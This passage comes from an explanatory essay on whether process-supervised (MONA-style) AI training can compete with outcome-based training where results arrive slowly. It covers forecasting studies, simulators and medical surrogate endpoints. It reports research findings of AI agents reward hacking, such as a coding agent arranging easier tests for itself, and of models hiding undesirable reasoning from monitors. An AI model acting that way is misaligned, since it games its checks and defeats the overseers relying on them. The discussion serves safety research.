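A ten-year project produces many results before it ends. A supplier answers a question about bolts the next day, an experiment finishes over the weekend, and a prototype breaks in the second week. Both kinds of system can read these results and change their plans. If the supplier's answer is worrying, a process-supervised AI can take it into account in its next proposal.

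When the prototype breaks, ordinary reinforcement learning can penalize the design decision that caused the failure, perhaps five steps earlier, and make similar decisions less likely. Under the scheme Byrnes describes, each training signal goes back only to the end of the previous step, so the failure can't change how the AI makes such decisions. The overseer may learn from the broken prototype and give similar designs lower scores in future projects. But this works only if the overseer correctly identifies what went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually find the cause by comparing many attempts.

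If intermediate results arrive every three days, a 90-day training run can include 30 rounds of feedback, even when the final outcome is ten years away. Counting only the ten-year delay therefore understates what the rival can learn. This is a greater threat to the slow-domain argument than any one of Byrnes's examples, because it explains where the rival would get the feedback to judge when to email a supplier or buy a standard.

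However, intermediate results are only proxies for the true outcome. A prototype can pass every test and still make a poor product. An agent that learns across steps can also learn to arrange easier tests for itself. Farquhar and colleagues' coding agent did this when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The rival therefore gains only as far as the intermediate results track what people want in the end.

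Some projects also produce few informative results along the way. A forecaster who predicts a policy's effects in thirty years may have only other people's opinions to go on for a long time. The objection from intermediate results is therefore strongest in engineering and laboratory science, where failures appear early, and much weaker in long-range forecasting.

### How much of the loss developers can recover

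One remedy is to let the overseer see the immediate consequence of a step before scoring it. Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, recommended this for AI agents that operate a computer. He thought it mostly safe and expected it to prevent many silly errors, such as approving a click on the wrong link. He was arguing that such an agent would be useful, and he took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

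For the aeroplane, the overseer could wait a day for the supplier's reply and then score the email. If the reply revealed that the factory tempers its bolts at the wrong temperature, even someone who had not followed the project would easily see the email's value. Waiting for the immediate result helps less with the laser standard, because the overseer would see the document arrive but still not know whether the AI learned anything new from it. It would not help with a prototype that breaks five steps after the mistake.

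Developers can't simply keep extending what the overseer sees. In one of MONA's experiments, reward hacking returned when the researchers based approval on the result of playing the task to the end, even though a frozen model made the remaining decisions.

The version of MONA that counts real rewards for $M$ further steps involves the same trade-off in a more controlled form. Suppose the AI emails the supplier, changes the bolt specification, orders a sample and then runs a load test. The test comes three steps after the email, so its result can reinforce the email only if $M$ is at least 3. If $M$ is 2, the overseer's approval has to stand in for the result. Rewards beyond the cut-off have no direct influence, whereas an ordinary discount factor would only make them count for less.

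But suppose that the AI's first step is to decide how strict the load test will be. With $M$ set to 3, a pass on a lenient test reinforces the decision to make it lenient. Training cannot reward useful preparation three steps back without also rewarding preparation for a cheat. Farquhar and colleagues add that once later rewards count, they also change how the agent will act at later steps, which changes what its earlier steps are worth. They find the combined effect hard to predict.

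In the grid experiment, the researchers could find a safe setting even with noisy approval, because they knew what the cheat looked like. A developer who worries about undetectable hacks would have to choose $M$ without that knowledge, so they would probably choose a low value and accept some loss of performance.

A different reply is that the overseer needs less knowledge than Byrnes supposes, because judging work is easier than producing it. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and that he often advises students whose ideas he thinks are excellent but would not have had himself. He concluded that his feedback could train an agent to be much better at research than he is, and that feedback from stronger researchers could improve it further. Farquhar and colleagues give the same reason for not requiring the overseer to be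 able to finish the plan alone.

Research is a good test case because the value of an idea may take years to become clear. But a proposal is written for outsiders and usually explains everything they need to know, while Byrnes's email to the bolt supplier comes from the middle of a project and makes sense only to someone who knows the rest. Lindner's experience with proposals is therefore weak evidence about such emails, and vice versa. Lindner's confidence that a student's idea is excellent is also only approval, and measuring how often he is right would require the eventual results.

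An AI could write up each intermediate step as a proposal, with the relevant history attached. This would give the overseer more of the context, but the AI would choose what to include, and training would favour whatever selection raised the score. Other AI systems could check the summary against the full record. The size of the loss probably depends more on how well such checks work than on whether judging is generally easier than producing.

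Process supervision may also make training more efficient. In some of the MONA team's experiments, Lindner said, good first steps were much easier to discover, and once training had reinforced them, the agent explored more from promising positions. This would be especially valuable in a slow domain, where attempts are scarce. But he expected approval to be expensive to collect, and he considered the overall efficiency unsettled. He did not claim that MONA could match the best system that outcome-based training might produce with a well-specified reward, but he thought it could go well beyond human performance and provide many of the benefits at much lower risk.

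In July 2023, Byrnes conceded that the loss might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, because they were not very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. He also worried that he had missed good counter-arguments by not looking hard enough. He argues from worked examples and offers no experiment that measures the loss.

### The pull towards a single metric

Even if process supervision does almost as well as outcome-based training when judged by true outcomes, developers may still abandon it. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which recommends process supervision, describes how adjusting a whole system to improve one metric could lead to this. The metric almost always improves, but the system's parts drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret them separately. Ought expected developers to face strong pressure to optimize most digital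 systems this way at some point, but less pressure if they got better at building process-based systems.

It also cited precedents from computer vision and language processing, where researchers began with structured systems and later replaced them with ones trained end to end, which performed much better on standard benchmarks. Those fields had quick and fairly clear measures of success, so these precedents are better evidence about fast domains than about slow ones.

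Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist the pressure by itself. If one component proposed changing some weights just because this improved the overall metric, another would reject the change because it would leave parts of the system without a clear role. A commenter on the post asked why the system's maintainers would include such a rule when they would strongly want to optimise for the metric. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to win on price. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general control network, and share the cost of training them with many other customers. That might well happen, but it would preserve only the modular structure, since the makers of each network could still train it on outcomes.

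This pressure can arise before the true outcome is known, as long as managers have a number to watch, such as quarterly sales. Like customers who compare advisers on early sales, a firm's own managers could mistake a rise in that number for real improvement and give up process supervision, even where it put the firm at almost no real competitive disadvantage. The pressure may be harder to resist when outcomes are slow, because evidence against the metric takes so long to arrive.

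### Step rewards in current practice

Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher, said in his 2025 interview with Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, is already close to MONA. Developers typically optimise one response at a time and do not pass reward back from later parts of the conversation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are further from MONA because, according to Lindner, they often receive a reward only at the end.

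Rewarding the individual steps of that reasoning would not necessarily make it safer. Lindner suspected it might teach a model to write reasoning that looks good while encoding the undesirable part in a form readers miss. Farquhar and colleagues saw ordinary reinforcement learning produce this kind of hidden encoding in a simulated loan-approval task. They advise developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward not to optimise over the whole task unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning.

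For 2025 systems, MONA's designers recommended that developers try better monitoring and detection of reward hacking before resorting to MONA. They made an exception for developers who care greatly about some safety property, can't accept even rare disguised failures, and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also expected developers to need such methods more as AI systems moved into complex settings with vague criteria for success. Their advice depends on how dangerous a system is and how reliably people can evaluate it, and they set no threshold for how long the outcomes take.

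Lindner's team had hoped to test MONA in much more realistic settings than it managed, and he told Filan that the trade-off between safety and performance was still an open question. He thought the best way to study it would be to pick a task for which people really wanted the best possible agent and see how well MONA could do.

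## The case that outcome-based training reaches slow domains anyway

A team might be able to use outcome-based training in a slow domain without waiting years for results. An AI adviser on factory investments, for example, could learn from factories built in 2015, whose results are already on record. The team could also train it on simulated consequences, or on quick tasks in other fields and count on the skill carrying over. If any of these methods works well, the team isn't limited to proxies. Process supervision might still be competitive, but only if it can use the same resources equally well.

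### Past decisions with known results

To build a training case, a developer picks a past date, collects what people knew at the time, and asks the model for a forecast or a choice. The outcome is already recorded, so the developer can grade the answer in seconds, even if the outcome took five years to arrive. The developer can then update the model and try it on the next batch the same afternoon.

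Researchers have mostly tried this on forecasting questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each one, they picked a random date before the question closed, gave a 14-billion-parameter language model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

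After training on a further 100,000 machine-written questions, the model was tested on 1,265 later questions. With seven of its forecasts combined for each answer, it scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market's prices. The trained model therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap to the market, although combining forecasts probably accounts for part of that. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary system wrote the extra questions.

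The same company reported a larger gain the next year. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size without this training scored 0.211. The starting score was hardly better than answering 50% every time, so the model had a lot of room to improve.

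In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast events using past news, because waiting for new events would be "too slow as a feedback loop for training". They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions that a model couldn't get right half the time by guessing, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these questions got a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model on 302 questions from the following months.

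Training on resolved cases clearly worked in all three studies, but the forecasts covered only the near future, at most several weeks ahead in *Future-as-Label*.

### AI forecasters against human ones

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with very good human ones on short-range questions. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Two months later, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human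 forecasters*.

The claim of parity is disputable. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since, a method it acknowledges grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, for which entrants are told the market price. By August, 442 entrants had done worse than if they had copied that price, and none had reliably beaten it.

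It is also unclear how much of this success comes from training on outcomes. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several language models. The Metaculus winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. These results show that AI can forecast well a few months ahead, but they are weaker evidence that it learned to do so from resolved cases.

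### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a developer asks a model whose training text runs to 2025 to judge a 2019 proposal for an office tower. The model knows that a pandemic emptied offices the following year. If it rejects the tower, the reward reinforces its use of hindsight, which will be no help with a tower proposed today. Telling the model to pretend that it is 2019 doesn't reliably help. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that later knowledge is especially likely to slip through when it bears on the question only causally, as the pandemic does here. (*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reviews models built to avoid this problem.)

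The question itself can also leak the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, although they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. A model trained with these leaks left in got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording. The choice of questions can reveal answers too. If "Will the minister resign by December?" is already on a list of resolved questions in June, the answer must be yes.

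The safest precaution is to train only on events that resolved after the model's training text ended, as *Future-as-Label* did. For slow outcomes, this brings back much of the wait. A factory approved in 2021 may have five-year results in 2026, but if the model's training text runs to 2025, it covers the first four years and leaves only one to forecast. To train on real five-year forecasts, the developer needs a model whose training text ends five years before the results.

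Such models exist, though they are small. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a family of them, each only on text from before a fixed date. They describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what someone could have forecast without hindsight. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text from before 1913. In principle, it could practise on questions that took decades to resolve. But it was trained on only 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than a leading model is, and learning to forecast the 1920s might help little with forecasting the 2030s.

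A developer could instead use cases that barely appear in the model's pretraining data. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests training on events that models recall poorly, and on invented counterfactual ones. A firm's private records would suit the first approach well. An insurer's files on thousands of unremarkable factories probably never appeared in any pretraining data, so the model couldn't recall what happened to a particular factory. The pretraining data would still cover the pandemic, so private records work best for outcomes that depend more on the individual case than on the state of the world.

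### Few independent cases

Thousands of old factories may contain much less information than their number suggests, because a single recession can ruin many of them at once. If $n$ cases all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, then for estimating their average success rate they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 10,000 factories and a correlation of only 0.05, that comes to about 20. Comparing factories that went through the same recession is less of a problem, because the shared shock largely cancels out. An adviser could therefore learn which sites do better than others from a single decade of records, but it would learn little about whether to build at all.

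The developer can't make up for this by training on the same cases repeatedly. Turtel and colleagues showed their Polymarket model each question only once, because further passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model learned what had happened instead of how to forecast. This limit hardly matters with a million weekly questions, but there may be only a few hundred comparable decisions about nuclear power stations or pension reforms.

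Resolved cases also tend to be those with quick outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects new questions every day, stores the model's forecasts, and trains on them when the answers arrive the next day. It discards any question whose answer it can't retrieve. That rule is sensible for daily training, but a developer who applied it to a mixture of projects would train an adviser mainly on those that finished early.

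Old cases can also become misleading as the world changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. One possible reason it gives is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which may work badly in a field changing so fast. Some experts it cites attribute the misses to one large correlated error instead of a faulty method. Either way, a model rewarded on older cases would have learned to rely on a historical pattern just as it stopped holding.

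### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Forecasting whether a factory will prosper is different from deciding which factory to build. Records show how the chosen option turned out and say nothing about the others. They also reflect the reasons for the choice. Suppose that firms usually built in cities where demand was strong and in the countryside where it was weak, with these invented results:

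| Local demand | City factories that succeeded | Rural factories that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Weak | 4 of 10 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All cases | 76 of 100 (76%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

If the records don't include demand, a well-trained forecaster will give city factories a 76% chance of success and rural ones 54%. Those forecasts are well calibrated for the factories that firms built. But an adviser that used them to choose sites would always pick the city, even though rural factories did better at both levels of demand.

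If the records do include demand, and firms sometimes chose differently in similar situations, a developer can estimate how well a new policy $\pi$ would have done by reweighting old cases:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of case $i$, $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the new policy would have made the recorded decision $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $b(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the original decision makers would have made it. A case gets more weight when the new policy is more likely than the original decision makers to make the recorded decision. The formula can't evaluate an option that nobody tried.

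This works reasonably well for single choices such as hiring, but badly for long projects. If a project involves ten decisions with two equally common options each, only about one past project in 1,024 followed any particular plan, so an archive of 10,000 projects would contain about ten that did. A plan as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37 would probably have no precedent, so the rival couldn't use the archive to find out whether it would have worked.

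Even a very good forecaster may not be able to fill the gap. A decision maker needs conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts that Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement. A conditional forecast may still lead to the wrong decision, since a party might win an election because the economy is already bad. Adding more variables can correct for this, as it did with demand in the factory example. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that using forecasts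 well may now be harder than making them.

Resolved cases therefore allow training on true outcomes, both for forecasts and for choices among options people have tried often enough. For anything else, the rival has to train its adviser on a forecaster's predictions, which are a proxy for outcomes. They may be a much better proxy than first-quarter sales, but an adviser trained to raise them will also learn to propose plans that the forecaster overrates.

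### Giving the overseer the same records

A process-supervised system can use the archive as well. The developer shows the overseer old proposals, asks it to score each one, and then reveals how the projects turned out. If the overseer is an AI model, it gets the same training as the rival's forecaster. *Vintage Large Language Models* argues that AI systems meant to improve people's judgement need "gold standard examples" for training and testing. Old proposals with known results could provide them.

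This seems compatible with MONA, which requires that approval not depend on what happens after the agent's own action. Data on other firms' factories from 2015 contain no information about that. This independence would weaken if the firm kept adding its own agent's results to the archive and retraining the overseer on them. The overseer would then gradually come to favour whatever had scored well for earlier versions of the agent, possibly including unnoticed reward hacks.

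Access to the same records helps both outcome-based training and process supervision, and it's hard to say which benefits more. Outcome-based training can grade a finished plan, while process supervision has to judge single steps, and archives usually record results for whole projects. A file may show that an aircraft programme failed without showing which email to a supplier would have saved it. For decisions of one or two steps, such as choosing a manager or a factory site, process supervision can use the records about as easily as outcome-based training can.

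An overseer may not need outcomes to be useful. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter forecaster without using the answers. The forecaster researches in stretches and ends each with a written summary of its evidence and current probabilities. A second model, GLM-5.2, scores each stretch separately for well-aimed searches, sound use of evidence and defensible probabilities. Fabricated facts earn a reward of −1. This is close to process supervision, although Chai and colleagues adopted it because outcomes are slow and noisy, and did not present it as a safety measure.

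On 126 Polymarket questions, this training lowered the forecaster's Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for market prices. Its overseer, GLM-5.2, scored 0.174 when it made forecasts itself. The forecaster had better tools, however, and was already ahead of GLM-5.2 before this stage. Most of the improvement came earlier, when the system of written summaries lowered the untrained model's score from 0.221 to 0.193 and practice at using the system lowered it to 0.162. A second version, trained on the same marks with a different algorithm, reached only 0.160.

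Chai and colleagues didn't train a version on outcomes for comparison, and the earlier Polymarket results come from different questions and models, so nobody can yet say whether marking the process instead makes forecasts less accurate. They also checked 150 forecasts by several leading models and found that those with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. But it might also be that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy, which would weaken the case for training on such marks. The forecasts cover only 30 questions, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

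### Simulated consequences

A simulator can show what would have happened under options that nobody took. For example, the adviser proposes a factory, a model of the market simulates ten years in a minute, and the adviser is rewarded with the simulated profit. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then run for as many rounds as the developer's computing budget allows and discover strategies that are not in any archive. AlphaGo could practise this way because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly.

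The Forecasting Research Institute similarly uses Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see what difference the change makes. Real records don't provide that comparison. The institute uses the game to test AI forecasters. A developer could also train an adviser on it, but the adviser would learn what works in Freeciv.

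Simulation has already helped with advice whose effects come a little later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate each answer as soon as they read it. A shopper might highly rate advice that a television has every feature they want, and find out only after buying it that one is missing. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) addresses this weakness with hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced advice that was more useful to users than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied.

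Finding out that a television lacks a feature is far easier to simulate than a decade of competition between factories. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in processes with many stages, and propose simulations that adapt to the situation as future work. Their results are good evidence that a simulated outcome can be a better proxy than a first impression, but they provide little evidence about how well it would stand in for outcomes that take years.

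The main difficulty is that training favors plans whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose the true values of 1,000 possible plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error to each. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest simulated value will appear about 4.6 better than average but actually be about 2.3 better. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the top plan will appear about 10.2 better than average but actually be about 1.0 better. The developer gains in both cases, but error makes up more of the apparent gain when the simulator is less accurate.

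Real simulators can do more harm than this, because their mistakes aren't random. If a market model leaves out competitors' reactions, it will overvalue every plan that provokes them. The adviser can learn to propose such plans, and more training will make it better at finding them. A developer could correct the model, but to detect a mistake about the tenth year, they would have to compare the simulation with real ten-year results. Those results come from the archive of resolved cases, so the simulator's mistakes can go uncorrected where the archive has gaps.

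For slow domains, a simulator supplies a proxy for the real outcome, though it may be a very good one where the process is well understood. Engineers can probably simulate how a bridge will age much better than economists can simulate how a pension reform will affect savings. Process supervision can use the simulator too, by letting the overseer consult it before scoring a step. But this makes approval depend partly on outcomes and gives up some of the protection against reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues regard hindsight simulation as a remedy for flattery and other single-step hacks, but one that may allow multi-step hacks. For very capable future systems, they would keep the overseer's judgement based on foresight and deal with flattery by other means.

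### Skill learned in faster fields

A rival team could also skip training in the slow domain and instead train a model on mathematics, programming and short forecasts, where results come quickly, then ask it about factories. If careful reasoning is much the same everywhere, this model may give better advice than one trained on poor proxies for factory profits. The argument about slow domains leaves out this kind of rival, which needs no proxy for those profits.

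There is good evidence that some skill carries over to other domains. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on automatically checked mathematics problems. The model's score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9. It also improved at open-ended conversation, as the table shows.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
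| None | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating worked mathematics solutions | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on checked mathematics | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half checked mathematics, half conversations scored by a reward model | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Imitating worked solutions hardly changed the conversation scores, so the improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning and not just from seeing more mathematics. But adding rewards for conversation improved both scores much further, so training on a usable proxy for the target task, where one exists, would work better than relying on mathematics alone. The starting model had also had no training as an assistant, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to give a complete answer. In both tests an AI judge compares the answers, so the scores reflect how well the advice reads but not whether it would work.

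Forecasting is a test closer to strategy. The forecasting model trained by Chandak and colleagues also became better calibrated on general-knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting. Its predictions about events up to 2028 contradicted one another less often, although consistent predictions can still all be wrong. But in another experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Skill doesn't always carry over even between two kinds of short-term forecast, so it's risky to assume that it will carry over to thirty-year policy.

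General-purpose models also seem to learn most of what specialised forecasters can do. Astral Codex Ten puts them only about six months behind. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, on human ratings, and on mathematics and code, so it is hard to know how much of their forecasting ability comes from outcome-based training. Specialised training can still make a large difference. In the comparison by Chai and colleagues, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.5 scored 0.205 with ordinary search tools, well behind their much smaller model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to the smaller model, scoring 0.153 with the same tools.

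Nobody has tested whether any of this extends to outcomes that take years. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but that competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters were people.

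Some researchers are trying to train models directly on subjects where no program can check the answer. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. This method needs no checker, but someone still has to supply the reference answer. Nobody has one yet for a question about a factory that opens next year, so the method could make better use of resolved cases but can't replace them.

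Skill from faster fields gives the developer a better model to start from, but it doesn't restore training on true outcomes in the slow domain, and strictly speaking it isn't a proxy for them either. A process-supervised system can start from the same model. It would then have an overseer's scores on factory decisions in addition to the general skill its rival has. If those scores are any good, the process-supervised system should be at least as good as its rival, so process supervision could leave the developer equally competitive or even more so.

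That advantage depends on developers using outcome-based training in the fast domains. A model trained on its final scores in long programming tasks may have learned to set up easy tests for itself, and process supervision in the slow domain wouldn't necessarily remove the habit. A developer who used process supervision everywhere to avoid this would lose some of the transferred skill, and so would be less competitive in slow domains as well as fast ones.

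## How well short-run measures stand in for long-run outcomes

A rival team with too few resolved cases and no simulator it trusts can still train its adviser on an early result, such as first-quarter sales. How much this helps depends on how closely early results track later ones. Doctors, economists and online platforms often have to decide before they know the outcome they care about, so they have compared many short-run measures with what eventually happened. Doctors and economists usually call such a measure a surrogate.

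### What makes a surrogate valid

It's easy to find an early measure that correlates with the outcome, but correlation isn't enough. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, he wanted a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect:

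$$\Pr(Y \mid S, W) = \Pr(Y \mid S)$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $S$ is the surrogate, and $W$ records whether the patient received the treatment. Once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing whether they were treated should not help you predict their outcome any better.

Suppose that 10% of untreated patients with irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of those with steady heartbeats (the numbers are invented). A drug gives every patient a steady heartbeat, so a doctor who treats a steady heartbeat as a surrogate for survival expects 5% of treated patients to die. But the drug is also toxic, and 12% die. The surrogate fails because a steady heartbeat goes with a 5% risk of death only in patients who haven't taken the drug.

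A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment affects the outcome only through it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden trait affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose the trait is motivation, and a worker whose motivation earns them an extra $1 this year earns an extra $2 later, $1 because of this year's success and $1 directly because of motivation. A training programme that raises this year's earnings by $1 without changing motivation will raise later earnings by only $1, but a forecast based on past workers would predict $2.

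A surrogate's validity also depends on the treatment. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may meet Prentice's criteria for a surrogate with one intervention and fail them with another. This is a problem for an AI adviser, since much of its value would come from proposing interventions that nobody has tried.

Prentice's criteria remain "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice", according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. One difficulty is that researchers can check the main criterion only if they have data on the treatment, the surrogate and the true outcome for the same people. A developer therefore needs some experiments that have already run to the end to validate a short-run measure.

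### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and raised mortality

In the 1980s, doctors hoped to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks by suppressing premature beats, a common type of irregular heartbeat. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six premature beats an hour, and assigned 755 to the drugs encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The researchers had first checked that a drug could suppress each patient's premature beats, so they had reason to expect, based on this short-run measure, that the treatment would help.

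NEJM Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so drugs that suppressed the premature beats made fatal rhythms more common. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that researchers continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, and stopped again in 1992 because more patients were dying on it.

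*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier, much smaller trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave the drug lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients still available on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. A system rewarded for preventing arrhythmias would have recommended lorcainide despite the higher number of deaths.

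These trials prove that a plausible surrogate can point in the wrong direction, but not that it often does. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have gone too far in applying the CAST result to patients with other heart conditions. Judging how often surrogates work requires many treatments with known results, which cancer research provides.

### Tumour measures and survival

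Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Researchers can test this surrogate by comparing each treatment's effect on progression-free survival with its effect on overall survival across finished trials. They usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects explain. A value of 1 would mean the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on survival perfectly.

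*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviewed 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates from 18 articles on colorectal cancer. High-quality evidence consistently supported only disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, which had a median $R^2$ of 0.92. In cancer that had spread, progression-free survival and the share of patients whose tumours shrank were low-quality surrogates.

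Other cancers give intermediate results. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* found an $R^2$ of 0.56 for progression-free survival. In breast cancer, *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* examined a later measure, the time until the disease progresses on the next treatment, and found an $R^2$ of 0.51 across 15 trials. The $R^2$ between the first reported results on this measure and survival after long follow-up was only 0.31. This lower figure is more relevant to a developer, who would be using early results to predict later ones, but it comes from only nine trials, and the data are compatible with no correlation.

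Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval is at least 0.85, as *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* explains. The interval for the 15 breast cancer trials runs from 0.20 to 0.89. The same paper cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogates, in which only 14% were later shown to improve survival. That figure probably underestimates the share that extend life, since some of the other drugs may do so without anyone having demonstrated it.

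Even a large gain in progression-free survival can be misleading. In the BELLINI trial, researchers added venetoclax or a placebo to two standard drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *Novel Non-Immunologic Agents for Relapsed and Refractory Multiple Myeloma* reports that median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months without it. But 14 patients died during treatment with venetoclax, compared with one on the placebo. The trial assigned twice as many of its 291 patients to venetoclax, so the death rates were about 7% and 1%. Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progression, but the delay in progression outweighed the extra deaths in this measure.

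Organisations that rely on surrogates don't always check them. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* looked at 18 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates but reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only six. An AI developer working to a shorter deadline might well check less.

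### Combining several early measures

Economists have tried to improve on single surrogates by combining them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two datasets. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment and their early results, but not the long-run outcome. The second covers other people, whose early results and long-run outcomes are both known. The method has three steps:

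1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the early results and people's background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the long-run outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will raise its graduation rate. In this invented example, each extra point in mathematics went with a 0.4-point higher graduation rate among earlier pupils, and each extra point in reading with a 0.2-point higher rate. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on graduation is

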